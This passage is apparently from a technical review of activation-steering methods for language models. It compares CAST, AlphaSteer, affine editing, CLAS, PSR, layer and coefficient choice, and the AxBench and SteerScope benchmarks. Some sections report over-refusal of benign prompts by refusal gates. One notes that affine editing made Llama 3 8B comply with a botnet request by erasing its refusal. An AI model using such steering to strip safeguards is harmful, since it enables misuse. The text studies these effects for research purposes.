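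Other researchers have confirmed that a gate can prevent most unnecessary refusals. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares steering along one refusal direction with and without a detector. Both versions resisted attacks about equally well, but adding the detector cut refusals of benign prompts from 86% to 12%, the same rate as with no defence. But the benign prompts came from the same collection that trained the detector, which made the test easy. Lee and colleagues' test had the same weakness, because their harmless training and test prompts both came from Alpaca.

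Results were less consistent when others applied CAST to new tasks. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used it to reduce toxic text and found that the gate often withheld the vector when it was needed. Toxicity therefore fell only slightly, especially in Gemma 2 2B, although the model's other abilities were unharmed. CAST worsened both general knowledge and fluency in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It did better in the 7B version, perhaps because larger models give the gate more information.

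### AlphaSteer: zero strength on harmless prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the threshold with a matrix Δ that they fit to data:

h → h + λ·Δh

Here λ is a strength the user sets. Δh should be close to zero for a harmless prompt and close to a refusal vector r for a harmful one. The vector r is the mean difference between activations on prompts the model refused and prompts it complied with.

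Sheng and colleagues construct Δ as the product of two matrices, MP, to make Δh vanish on harmless prompts. The matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space of activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts, meaning the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. They then fit M by regularised regression on 2,000 harmful prompts, so that MPh is close to r for those prompts.

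Suppose activations are two-dimensional, with harmless ones along the first axis, at points such as (3, 0) and (5, 0), and harmful ones near (5, 2). The projection keeps only the second coordinate, h₂, and the regression gives Δh = (h₂/2)·r. Harmless prompts receive no steering, harmful prompts receive r, and an ambiguous prompt at (4, 1) receives half of r.

The full method has the same form. Since the target is r for every harmful prompt, the formula for the regression's solution reduces to Δ = r·wᵀ for some vector w, and the steering rule becomes

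h → h + λ·(w·h)·r

So although Δ has nearly 17 million entries for Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer adds a fixed vector scaled by a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Like CAST, it gates steering based on the activation, but it varies the strength gradually instead of turning steering on or off.

The method's guarantee is looser than Sheng and colleagues suggest when they describe it as theoretically grounded. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and probably no direction is exactly perpendicular to all 14,000 harmless activations. The researchers therefore treat the 60% of directions in which those activations are smallest as the null space. The method can still steer the model on harmless prompts unlike those in the collection. When the researchers reduced the collection to 3,000 prompts, Llama's average over four tests of usefulness fell from 67 to 53.

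The AlphaSteer paper compares its method with CAST and with adding the same refusal vector r to every input. The jailbreak column shows the average refusal rate across seven methods of disguising harmful requests. XSTest contains safe questions that sound dangerous, and GSM8K contains school math problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks refused | Safe XSTest questions answered | GSM8K accuracy |
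|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 49 | 92 | 81 |
| | Always r | 100 | 4 | 65 |
| | AlphaSteer | 93 | 91 | 84 |
| | CAST | 83 | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 21 | 97 | 96 |
| | Always r | 100 | 72 | 1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| | CAST | 67 | 94 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25 | 82 | 79 |
| | Always r | 99 | 6 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98 | 79 | 79 |
| | CAST | 73 | 76 | 0 |

AlphaSteer and "always r" use the same refusal vector, which was already close to perfect at producing refusals. AlphaSteer provides at most 7 points less protection than "always r" and keeps almost all of each model's usefulness. Because the vector is the same, this improvement comes entirely from varying its strength.

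CAST left most safe XSTest questions alone but scored zero on mathematics in all three models. Sheng and colleagues traced the failure in Llama to the condition score, which placed mathematics problems on the harmful side of the threshold. A search that maximises accuracy on one set of harmless prompts does not prevent this. But the gate can't fully explain the zero score, because Llama still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems when Sheng and colleagues added r to every input. CAST must also have used a more damaging behaviour vector or a greater strength.

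AlphaSteer had an advantage here because its harmless collection included 900 mathematics problems. But removing them made little difference to GSM8K accuracy, which stayed at 84% for Llama and fell from 95% to 91% for Qwen.

School mathematics is far from any harmful request, so it is a poor test of how precisely a gate separates harmful from harmless prompts. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) use closer cases. They collected harmful requests that each model had answered, then generated 19 rewordings of each request and 10 harmless prompts with a similar structure or the same alarming words. They tested plain steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, which scales its strength by a signal of harmfulness, on four models. They found severe over-refusal of the harmless prompts, even in cases where scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed. Unchanged benchmark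 scores, which Sheng and colleagues and many earlier papers offer as evidence of few side effects, can therefore miss the errors that a refusal gate is most likely to make.

### Accounting for how much of the behaviour is already present

CAST and AlphaSteer steer only the inputs that need it. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) also vary the steering strength with the input, but they aim to make a given coefficient produce the same behaviour on every input.

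Let m₋ be the average activation on negative examples and v the mean difference. Their method, affine concept editing, first measures how far an activation has already moved from the negative average towards the positive one:

a(h) = (h − m₋)·v / ‖v‖²

This is 0 at the negative average and 1 at the positive average. The method then adds only what is missing:

h → h + (c − a(h))·v

With c = 1, an activation at 0.1 moves up by 0.9 and one at 0.8 moves up by 0.2, so both end at 1. CAA would add 1 to both, moving them to 1.1 and 1.8. Stopping at c directly addresses the overshooting that Im and Li suspected when the mean difference made already positive examples worse.

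"Affine" refers to the reference point m₋. A related method, directional ablation, removes a behaviour by setting h·v to zero, which assumes that zero means the behaviour is absent. Because of the shared offset, zero may be a value that activations never normally take. In a model based on RWKV, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, directional ablation produced gibberish, while affine editing with c = 0 produced coherent text.

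Marshall and colleagues tested refusal on ten models, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. With the steering coefficient c set to 0, CAA changes nothing, so Llama 3 8B still refused to help create a botnet. Affine editing made it comply at c = 0 and refuse even to give career advice at c = 1. Affine editing also brought refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts closer together than CAA did, though they nearly coincided only at about c = −0.5 and c = 1.5. Both methods use the same mean difference, so the gain over CAA comes from how strongly each one steers. Affine editing is useful for someone who wants full control of a behaviour, but it would make a chatbot's unnecessary refusals more uniform rather than reduce them.

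### Learning the strength from examples

Two methods from 2026 train the steering strength by gradient descent. The published results for both seem to come only from the researchers who devised them.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, start from an existing vector v at each layer and steer every token as follows:

h → h + (w·h + b)·v

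They call w, together with the constant b, a sensing vector. Their method, CLAS, starts the sensing vectors at zero and trains them to make about ten example answers more probable, with the model and v frozen. The formula is almost the same as AlphaSteer's, but CLAS fits w to the desired output text instead of a target activation. The steering strength can also change sign within one answer. In a demonstration, CLAS made one field of a structured reply more positive and another more negative, which no fixed coefficient can do.

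In an ablation, Hsu and colleagues tested the same vectors with a fixed coefficient, the gate from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), and CLAS. The DSAS gate multiplies a shared coefficient by a probe's estimate of whether the input needs steering. The table shows average accuracy over 11 tasks when the vectors are mean differences.

| Model | Fixed coefficient | DSAS gate | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
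| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0% | 67.7% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% |

The gate added nothing in this experiment because every test prompt called for the target behaviour. A gate helps on inputs that should not be steered.

CLAS did better than a fixed coefficient in every model, with the largest gains on tasks such as avoiding repetition and reasoning step by step. With vectors from a different kind of probe, it gained an average of 34 points on GSM8K across the models. It did no better at refusing toxic requests, scoring 94.5% against 95.0% for a fixed coefficient, and it was 5 points worse at making the model use pompous vocabulary.

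It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from responding to context, because CLAS also lets steering strength differ between layers. The fixed method used one coefficient for all layers, which Hsu and colleagues chose by grid search. CLAS trains a separate sensing vector at each layer, about 131,000 numbers in all for Llama 3.1 8B. An intermediate version that trained only b would give each layer its own constant strength, but the table doesn't include one.

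An experiment with random vectors also suggests that CLAS does more than scale a meaningful direction. On Qwen, random vectors scored 32% with a fixed coefficient and 72% with CLAS, while mean differences scored 69% with a fixed coefficient. On both Llama 3.1 models, random vectors with CLAS did worse than mean differences with a fixed coefficient, and on every model CLAS worked better with meaningful vectors than with random ones. Still, training w is a small amount of fine-tuning, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

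Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, base steering strength on how prompting changes a model's activations. They have a model answer with an instruction such as "be sycophantic", then run the same answer through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations is the instruction's effect at each token. This effect was large at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas CAA adds the same vector at every token.

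Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models imitate this pattern:

h → h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·v

The maximum sets the strength to zero wherever w·h + b is negative, so PSR can leave some tokens unsteered. Unlike CLAS, PSR trains v along with w and b. The preferred objective minimises the squared distance between the steered activations and those the instruction produces, at the steered layer and later ones. Heyman and Vandeputte train only on answers in which the instruction worked and the text remained coherent, so PSR can in principle do better than the prompts it learns to imitate.

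Heyman and Vandeputte also trained constant vectors with the same objective, which helps separate the gain from a better vector from the gain from varying the strength token by token. For three personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B, at equal coherence, a mean difference scored 46 out of 100, a trained constant vector 79 and PSR 91, so most of the gain in that model came from a better vector. In Qwen2.5 7B, the corresponding scores were 75, 72 and 83, so only varying the strength helped. These scores are for steering at one layer. When they steered every layer of the Llama model, the constant vectors scored 98.9 and PSR 98.6, so varying the strength gave no further gain.

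## Choosing layers and coefficients, and steering at several layers

The layer and coefficient can matter as much as the method used to construct the vector. When *ORBIT* (2026) tested CAA on Llama 3.1 8B with a combination of humour and sycophancy, the score ranged from 0.7 (layers 4 and 28) to 6.1 (layer 16) with the same coefficient. But coherence fell to 50 at layer 16, so the highest-scoring layer also produced very poor text. In a separate test of coefficients, CAA scored highest at twice its usual setting, where coherence had dropped from 92 to 73.

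### Dose depends on the length of the activation

A coefficient means little by itself. What matters more is the length of the added vector relative to the activation, which we can call the dose:

dose = |c| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Suppose the steering vector v has length 5 and the coefficient c is 2, so the added vector has length 10. If the activation has length 50, the added vector is 20% as long as the activation. Activations tend to grow through the model because every layer adds to the residual stream. If the activation has length 100 at a later layer, the same vector and coefficient give only 10%. A researcher who tests both layers with c = 2 and gets a larger effect at the earlier one can't tell whether that layer is a better place to steer or the added vector was just twice as large relative to the activation.

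*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling every vector to the current activation:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · v̂

Here v̂ has length 1, so α = 0.2 gives a 20% dose at any layer of any model. This works only for methods that add a vector. Methods that rotate the activation have an angle to tune instead, and no angle obviously corresponds to a 20% dose.

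Equal doses still have different effects at different layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested CAA on four models and found that a 20% dose of one behaviour's vector changed the scores for other behaviours by an average of 0.036 when added 42% of the way through the model, compared with averages of 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths tested. Middle layers therefore seem more sensitive, at least to these vectors, for reasons other than dose.

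### CAA's layer sweep

Panickssery and colleagues chose CAA's layer by adding and subtracting each layer's own vector with a coefficient of 1. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. They then tried other coefficients at the best layer.

They acknowledge that this could have skewed the result, because the vectors' lengths still differed between layers and another layer might have done better with a different coefficient.

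In another experiment, Panickssery and colleagues added the layer 13 vector at other layers. Its effect was even larger at some earlier layers but fell steeply around layer 17. The larger effect may occur because activations are shorter at those earlier layers, so a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally more. Differences in activation length probably can't explain such a sudden fall. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by layer 17 the model may already have used the relevant information. They didn't test layer 17's own vector in this experiment, so it might still work there.

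The flaw in the main sweep seems to have mattered little for Llama 2 7B. *How Far Can You Steer?* tried coefficients from −2 to 2 at nine layers for each behaviour and selected layers 11 to 13. However, it centred those nine layers on the layer with the largest effect at a coefficient of 1, so it could still have missed a distant layer that needed stronger steering.

The best layers differ between models. The same procedure selected layers 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B, but 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has only 28 layers. Choosing the layer before the coefficient remains common. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that process images and text, also compares layers at coefficients of +1 and −1 and tunes the coefficient afterwards.

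Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, repeated the sweep on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, for refusal only. The effect peaked about 40% of the way through the layers and became smaller as the models grew. They fitted the peak effect y to the number of parameters x, in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

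This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B, so nearly all the decline is between the 7B and 13B models. The formula has three adjustable constants and the study has only three models, so a close fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential. Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models weakens the vector's effect. The vectors may also have been smaller relative to the larger models' activations, because the study didn't scale them to the length of each model's activations.

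### Why a stronger push can stop helping

Even at the right layer, increasing the coefficient helps only up to a point. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse this in a simplified model where steering acts just before the final conversion to probabilities. Each possible next token k has a score, and adding c·v raises that score by c·sₖ, where sₖ measures how well the token matches v. The token's probability pₖ then changes as follows:

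d(log pₖ)/dc = sₖ − Σⱼ pⱼsⱼ

The sum is the average slope over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more probable as long as its own slope is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with higher slopes, which raises the average until it exceeds the token's slope. Each token's probability therefore has a single peak, except that tokens with the highest slope keep becoming more probable and those with the lowest slope keep becoming less probable.

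For example, take three tokens with slopes of 2, 1 and 0 and initial probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%. The second token's probability peaks at 32% when c ≈ 2.25. By c = 4 it has fallen to 14%, and the first token has 84%. If the second token is a sensible word and the first is one that the model would repeat endlessly, the best coefficient is near 2. On a prompt where the first token starts at 0.1% and the third at 90.9%, the second token's probability peaks at c ≈ 3.4.

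The best coefficient thus depends on the prompt, which supports using methods such as CLAS that learn the strength from examples. The proof assumes that each concept has its own set of tokens and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Real models don't meet these conditions, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues also report the predicted patterns in experiments on eleven language models.

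The largest coefficient that leaves the text readable may still harm other abilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* therefore looked for the coefficient that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a limit. It did this for 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable coefficient | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
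|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The test was strict because even the lower end of each 95% confidence interval had to stay within the limit, so some of the failures at the 1-point limit may reflect uncertainty instead of real damage. But the limit applied to only three benchmarks. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, which wasn't one of them, fell by 10 points on average, although the decline was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

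### Finding a good layer with fewer tests

Searching over layers and coefficients together multiplies the work. With 22 layers and five coefficients, a full search takes 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, reduce this by ranking layers before any steering. They project the training activations onto the mean difference and compute how well the two groups separate:

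d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

The means and variances are those of the projected positive and negative examples. Computing d′ takes almost no extra work because building the vector already produces the activations.

Across five behaviours and three models, testing only the three layers with the highest d′ gave a median of 97% of the full search's improvement and took 15 runs instead of 110. Testing only the top layer gave 83%. With vectors built from written answers and tested on open-ended generation, testing three layers gave a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the activations came from.

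Some large misses don't show up in the medians. For hallucination in Gemma 2 9B, the full search raised the score from 32% to 96%, while the best of the three layers reached only 76%. Each score comes from 50 questions, so it could easily be several points off.

### Why vectors at several layers interfere

Steering at several layers might seem to allow a gentler push at each one. The difficulty is that an early change alters the activations that later layers receive. Let f(h) be what a layer adds to the residual stream, so that the next activation is h + f(h). The mean difference at the next layer is then

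v_next = v + (mean difference in f)

The next layer's steering vector, v_next, already contains v, the vector from the earlier layer. If the next layer responds to an added v roughly as it does to the natural difference between the examples, adding v at the earlier layer already shifts the next layer's activation by about v_next. Adding v_next there as well roughly doubles the shift.

Zou and colleagues steered several layers with contrast vectors, which are computed separately for each input. They changed the earliest layer first, computed the next layer's contrast vector with that change in place, and repeated this for each later layer they steered. Each vector therefore reflects the steering at earlier layers.

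Transport methods such as Linear-AcT replace the added vector with a map. For each entry of the activation, Linear-AcT fits a straight line that makes the values from the source examples resemble those from the target examples. If an entry has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the source and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the target, a suitable map is

T(x) = 5 + 2(x − 2)

For example, Linear-AcT's map T could move an entry from 2 to 5 or from 3 to 7, whereas adding the mean difference would move those values to 5 and 6. The user chooses a strength λ between 0 and 1, and the entry x becomes (1 − λ)x + λT(x). The entry reaches the target range at λ = 1, so overshooting is less likely than with an unlimited coefficient. Linear-AcT also fits its maps one layer at a time, with the earlier maps already applied, for the same reason that Zou and colleagues recomputed their vectors.

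Results from steering at more layers are mixed. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from fine-tuned weights. For one version of the method, steering at all layers instead of one raised the average score for following the desired style from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model, barely changed it on Gemma (32.0% to 34.3%), and lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% on Mistral.

Part of the difference may again come from dose. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3 8B towards six personality traits and beliefs, using yes/no questions. They ranked layers by the effect of steering each one alone and added CAA vectors at the top few, with a coefficient of 1 at each. The average probability of the answer that matched the trait rose from 78% without steering to 85% with one layer and 86% with two, but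 fell to 82% with three. With four layers it was 4 points below the unsteered model, and the text was far less fluent. Halving the coefficient at all four layers turned that loss into a gain of 10 points and removed almost all the damage to fluency.

The halving follows a rule that divides the coefficient by √K when steering K layers. This keeps the total length constant if the vectors are perpendicular, but vectors from the most effective layers of Llama had an average cosine similarity of 0.65. Four vectors of length 1 with that similarity have a combined length of √(4 + 12 × 0.65), or 3.4. Dividing by √4 leaves 1.7, still well above the length of one vector. Comparing single-layer with multi-layer steering therefore requires tuning the coefficient separately for each setup.

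### Choosing layers for each input

The layer that works best for a behaviour on average may not be the best for a particular prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found that the best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama 2 7B Chat and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Choosing the best layer for each question in hindsight raised CAA's steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model.

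A small network was trained to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Using the predicted layer raised average steerability over 13 behaviours from 1.26 to 1.50 on Llama (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 on Qwen (12%), far less than choosing the best layer in hindsight had suggested was possible. A method that predicts a new vector for each input did better even at a fixed layer, scoring 2.10 on Llama and 1.89 on Qwen. Steering at the top two predicted layers improved CAA further on multiple-choice questions, but the method with predicted vectors still worked better with one layer.

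Nelwan and Wicaksono examined where such gains come from. They tested all 4,960 ways to choose three of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, on every question for the six traits. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, in the probability of the matching answer, excluding questions where the unsteered model already gave that answer a probability of at least 99%.

| How the three layers are chosen | Needs the correct answer? | Llama | Aya |
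|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed triple, the best on training questions | No | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed triples, one for each predicted answer | No | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Trained network ranks the layers for each question | No | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Layers with the largest separate effects on each question | Yes | 31.4 | 18.3 |
| Best of all 4,960 triples for each question | Yes | 32.5 | 21.7 |

When the correct answers were available, ranking layers for each question scored 6 points higher on Llama than always steering at the same three layers, and more than 2 points higher on Aya. Searching all the combinations added another 1.2 points on Llama and 3.4 on Aya. But the correct answers wouldn't be available in real use, and the network that ranked layers without them scored slightly below the fixed three layers on Aya.

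Most of the gain available in practice came from inferring direction, meaning whether the matching answer was "yes" or "no". A simple classifier predicted this from the prompt with a 3.4% error rate. Using its prediction to choose between two fixed triples added almost 5 points on both models. The trained ranking scored only 0.2 points higher than this method on Llama and 5.5 points lower on Aya.

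A fixed set of layers can favour the word "yes" as well as the trait, so it helps when "yes" is the answer that matches the trait and hurts when "no" is. The gain is therefore partly an artefact of the test, since most real requests don't have a yes/no answer to predict. Some of the variation between inputs was genuine, however, because in all 12 cases tested, a question's own best layers worked better than those of another question with the same answer.

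The larger experiment, on 135 traits, is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it compared the trained ranking only with a single set of layers chosen by an earlier method, LayerNavigator. The trained ranking did better on 132 to 135 traits on Llama and 122 to 128 on Aya, depending on the settings. But LayerNavigator had made matching answers less likely for three of the six main traits on Aya, and the two fixed triples would have been a much harder test.

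The same doubt applies to Gadgil and colleagues' multiple-choice results, since their network might also have learned to predict the answer. That probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because they also found gains on most tests with full written answers.

### AUSteer and the size of component gains

AUSteer chooses individual entries of an activation instead of whole layers. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that adding a vector changes thousands of entries, some of which help while others do harm. AUSteer works as follows:

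1. For each entry, count the share r of contrast pairs in which its value is higher in the positive example.
2. Keep up to 100 entries that differ most consistently, whether they are higher or lower.
3. Multiply an entry that is usually higher by 1 + αr, and one that is usually lower by 1 − αr′, where r′ is the share of pairs in which it is lower.

The multiplication changes larger entries more. It can also reverse the sign of entries that are usually lower, although Feng and colleagues say that it preserves the sign. Their best values of α were between 8 and 100, and even with α = 8, an entry with r′ = 0.9 is multiplied by −6.2.

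They tested the parts of the method on Gemma 2 9B by replacing them one at a time. The figures are average accuracies over five reasoning and mathematics tasks.

| Version | Average accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUSteer | 83.96% | |
| Same strength for all chosen entries | 83.04% | −0.92 |
| Entries chosen by the size of their difference | 83.12% | −0.84 |
| Fixed vector added to the chosen entries | 82.05% | −1.91 |
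| Entries chosen at random | 79.08% | −4.88 |

Choosing relevant entries clearly matters, since random ones barely improved on the unsteered model's 78.21%. But AUSteer's method for locating them added only 0.84 points over an existing method, and adapting the strength to each entry added 0.92. The test sets have 300 to 3,270 questions, so each average has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. Comparing versions on the same questions makes the differences more precise, but gains below one point on one model are still weak evidence that a component is worth having.

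### How tuning budgets can decide a comparison

Gains this small are easy to create by tuning one method more than another. If every setting of a method has a true accuracy of 70% and a researcher tests each on 50 questions, the standard error is 6.5 points. On average, the best of two settings will then appear about 4 points better than it is, and the best of 100 about 16 points better, if their errors are independent. Neighbouring layers usually behave alike, so the real inflation is smaller. Reporting the score on fresh questions removes this inflation, but a method tuned over more settings than the baseline can still gain an advantage by finding one that really is better.

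It is hard to tell from the AUSteer paper how much of the method's gain comes from tuning. Feng and colleagues tried values up to 100 for both the strength and the number of entries. They report tuning the baselines as well, but they copied several baseline scores from earlier papers. They also tested separate versions of AUSteer for attention heads and feedforward layers. On Llama 2 7B, the feedforward version averaged 61.3% and the attention version 59.6%, compared with 59.5% for SADI, the strongest baseline. On Qwen3 8B, the attention version did better. Choosing the better version for each model adds another round of tuning. In AUSteer's favour, it still reached 61.0% on Llama 2 when its settings were chosen with only 100 validation examples.

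Other papers search much less. *COLD-Steer* (2026) searches only layers 15 and 30 and fixes the strength at 1, after finding that this worked best across methods. A narrow search takes little compute and can be fair, but it favours methods that work well at the layers searched. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) reports results from both a broad search and a two-layer search, and advises readers to interpret them separately. AxBench selects a coefficient for each concept.

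In Nelwan and Wicaksono's tests on Llama, the search budget changed which method won. They compared their trained ranking with the two fixed triples in 12 tests, covering six traits and two rules for setting the coefficient. When they chose the fixed triples by searching all 4,960 combinations, which took 992,000 model runs per test, the trained ranking won four tests. When they limited the search to 6,400 runs, the number needed for the ranking's training data, the ranking won eight. On Aya, the fixed triples won all 12 tests with either budget.

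## Comparisons of many methods under the same conditions

The papers that introduced the main steering methods tested them so differently that nobody can rank the methods from the published scores.

| Method | Models | Task | Metric | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | GPT-2-XL, later OPT and Llama-3-8B | Topics, toxicity, film-review sentiment | Perplexity, word counts, toxicity score, success rate | Simple prompt, rival decoding methods |
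| ITI | LLaMA-7B, Alpaca, Vicuna | TruthfulQA, written answers | Truthfulness × informativeness | Example answers in the prompt |
| Reading vector (LAT) | Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Accuracy | ActAdd variant |
| Mean-centring | GPT-2 Small, GPT-2-XL, GPT-J | Toxic comments, story genres, tasks such as naming capitals | Toxicity score, accuracy | Uncentred average, ActAdd |
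| CAA | Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B | Seven behaviours such as corrigibility | Probability of the matching answer, GPT-4 rating from 0 to 10 | System prompt, fine-tuning |
| BiPO | Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B | Traits such as power-seeking, refusal | GPT-4 rating from 1 to 4, compliance rate | CAA, mean difference over written answers, LoRA |
| CAST | Seven chat models, 1.8B to 32B | Refusing only harmful requests | Refusal rate | The same vector without the gate |

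Papers that share a dataset or a judge still use it differently. The ITI paper scores written answers to TruthfulQA, while the LAT paper scores multiple-choice answers. The GPT-4 ratings for CAA and BiPO are on different scales. Only three of the seven papers compared their new method with another method in the table, and none of them with more than one.

Im and Li compared four kinds of vector under more equal conditions, but on only one model. Two benchmarks, AxBench and SteerScope, cover many more methods.

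### AxBench

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025. It has 500 concepts per layer for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are labels that language models wrote for sparse-autoencoder features, such as "Layout attributes in a UI design context" and "Biographical information about a person".

Each method gets up to 144 training examples per concept, half of which contain the concept. The steered model then answers ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths. Five of the instructions determine the best strength for that concept, and the other five determine the score.

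The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contains the concept (C), whether it relates to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.33. A method therefore scores 0 for a good answer that leaves out the concept, or for gibberish that contains it.

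One example task was to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiment. The answer produced by prompting compared natural selection to an artist chiselling a sculpture. The judge rated it 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5. The answer produced with a sparse-autoencoder feature described natural selection as "a resounding success" and praised the energy of the participants. The judge rated it 1 for relevance, so its overall score was 1.2.

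Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
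| LoReFT | 0.741 | |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | |
| LoRA | 0.615 | |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Principal component (PCA) | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector (SSV) | 0.026 | 0.912 |

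The mean difference is one of the best detectors, but its steering score is barely a quarter as high as prompting's. Linear probes detect concepts as well as the mean difference does but are nearly useless for steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detects the concept in the training examples raised detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering. Good detection is easy on this test, since a classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914.

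The scores near 0.1 may reflect no steering effect. An unsteered model scores above zero because some of its answers happen to contain the concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports 0.15 to 0.17 for three unsteered models on 50 AxBench concepts, although with a different judge.

The result for LAT applies only to the version with random pairs, whereas Zou and colleagues had used the version with opposite instructions for steering.

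The prompting baseline is strong. GPT-4o-mini wrote a separate prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples of what to write. Prompting also improved much more with model size than steering did. Averaged over the two layers, prompting's score rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model, where it scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698.

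### SteerScope

AxBench measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a broader benchmark, SteerScope. The paper tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, using AxBench's concepts but new training answers from another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how strongly the concept appears in the answers, and eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data.

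A separate test by Yang and colleagues on 50 text concepts allows a rough check of AxBench's ranking. The next table shows AxBench scores at layer 20 beside the gains over the unsteered model in that test for English prompts. The two columns measure different quantities, so the order of the methods matters more than the exact values.

| Method | 2B: AxBench | 2B: SteerScope | 9B: AxBench | 9B: SteerScope |
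|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.844 | 1.075 | 1.028 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.877 | 0.777 | 0.917 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.798 | 0.602 | 0.690 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.449 | 0.630 | 0.576 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.322 | 0.346 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.151 | 0.074 | 0.191 | 0.079 |
| LAT | 0.130 | 0.053 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| PCA | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.096 |
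| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.108 | 0.212 |
| SSV | 0.001 | 0.359 | 0.024 | 0.057 |

The two sets of results agree well except on SSV. A different group, using different training texts, again found that the mean difference performed much worse than ReFT-r1 but better than LAT and PCA. This is one of the better replications in the steering literature, although both benchmarks use the same models and the same judge.

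Yang and colleagues also tested newer methods, and those trained on the model's output did best:

- A-PSR, the version of PSR that steers every layer, gained 0.947 on the 2B model and 1.180 on the 9B model.
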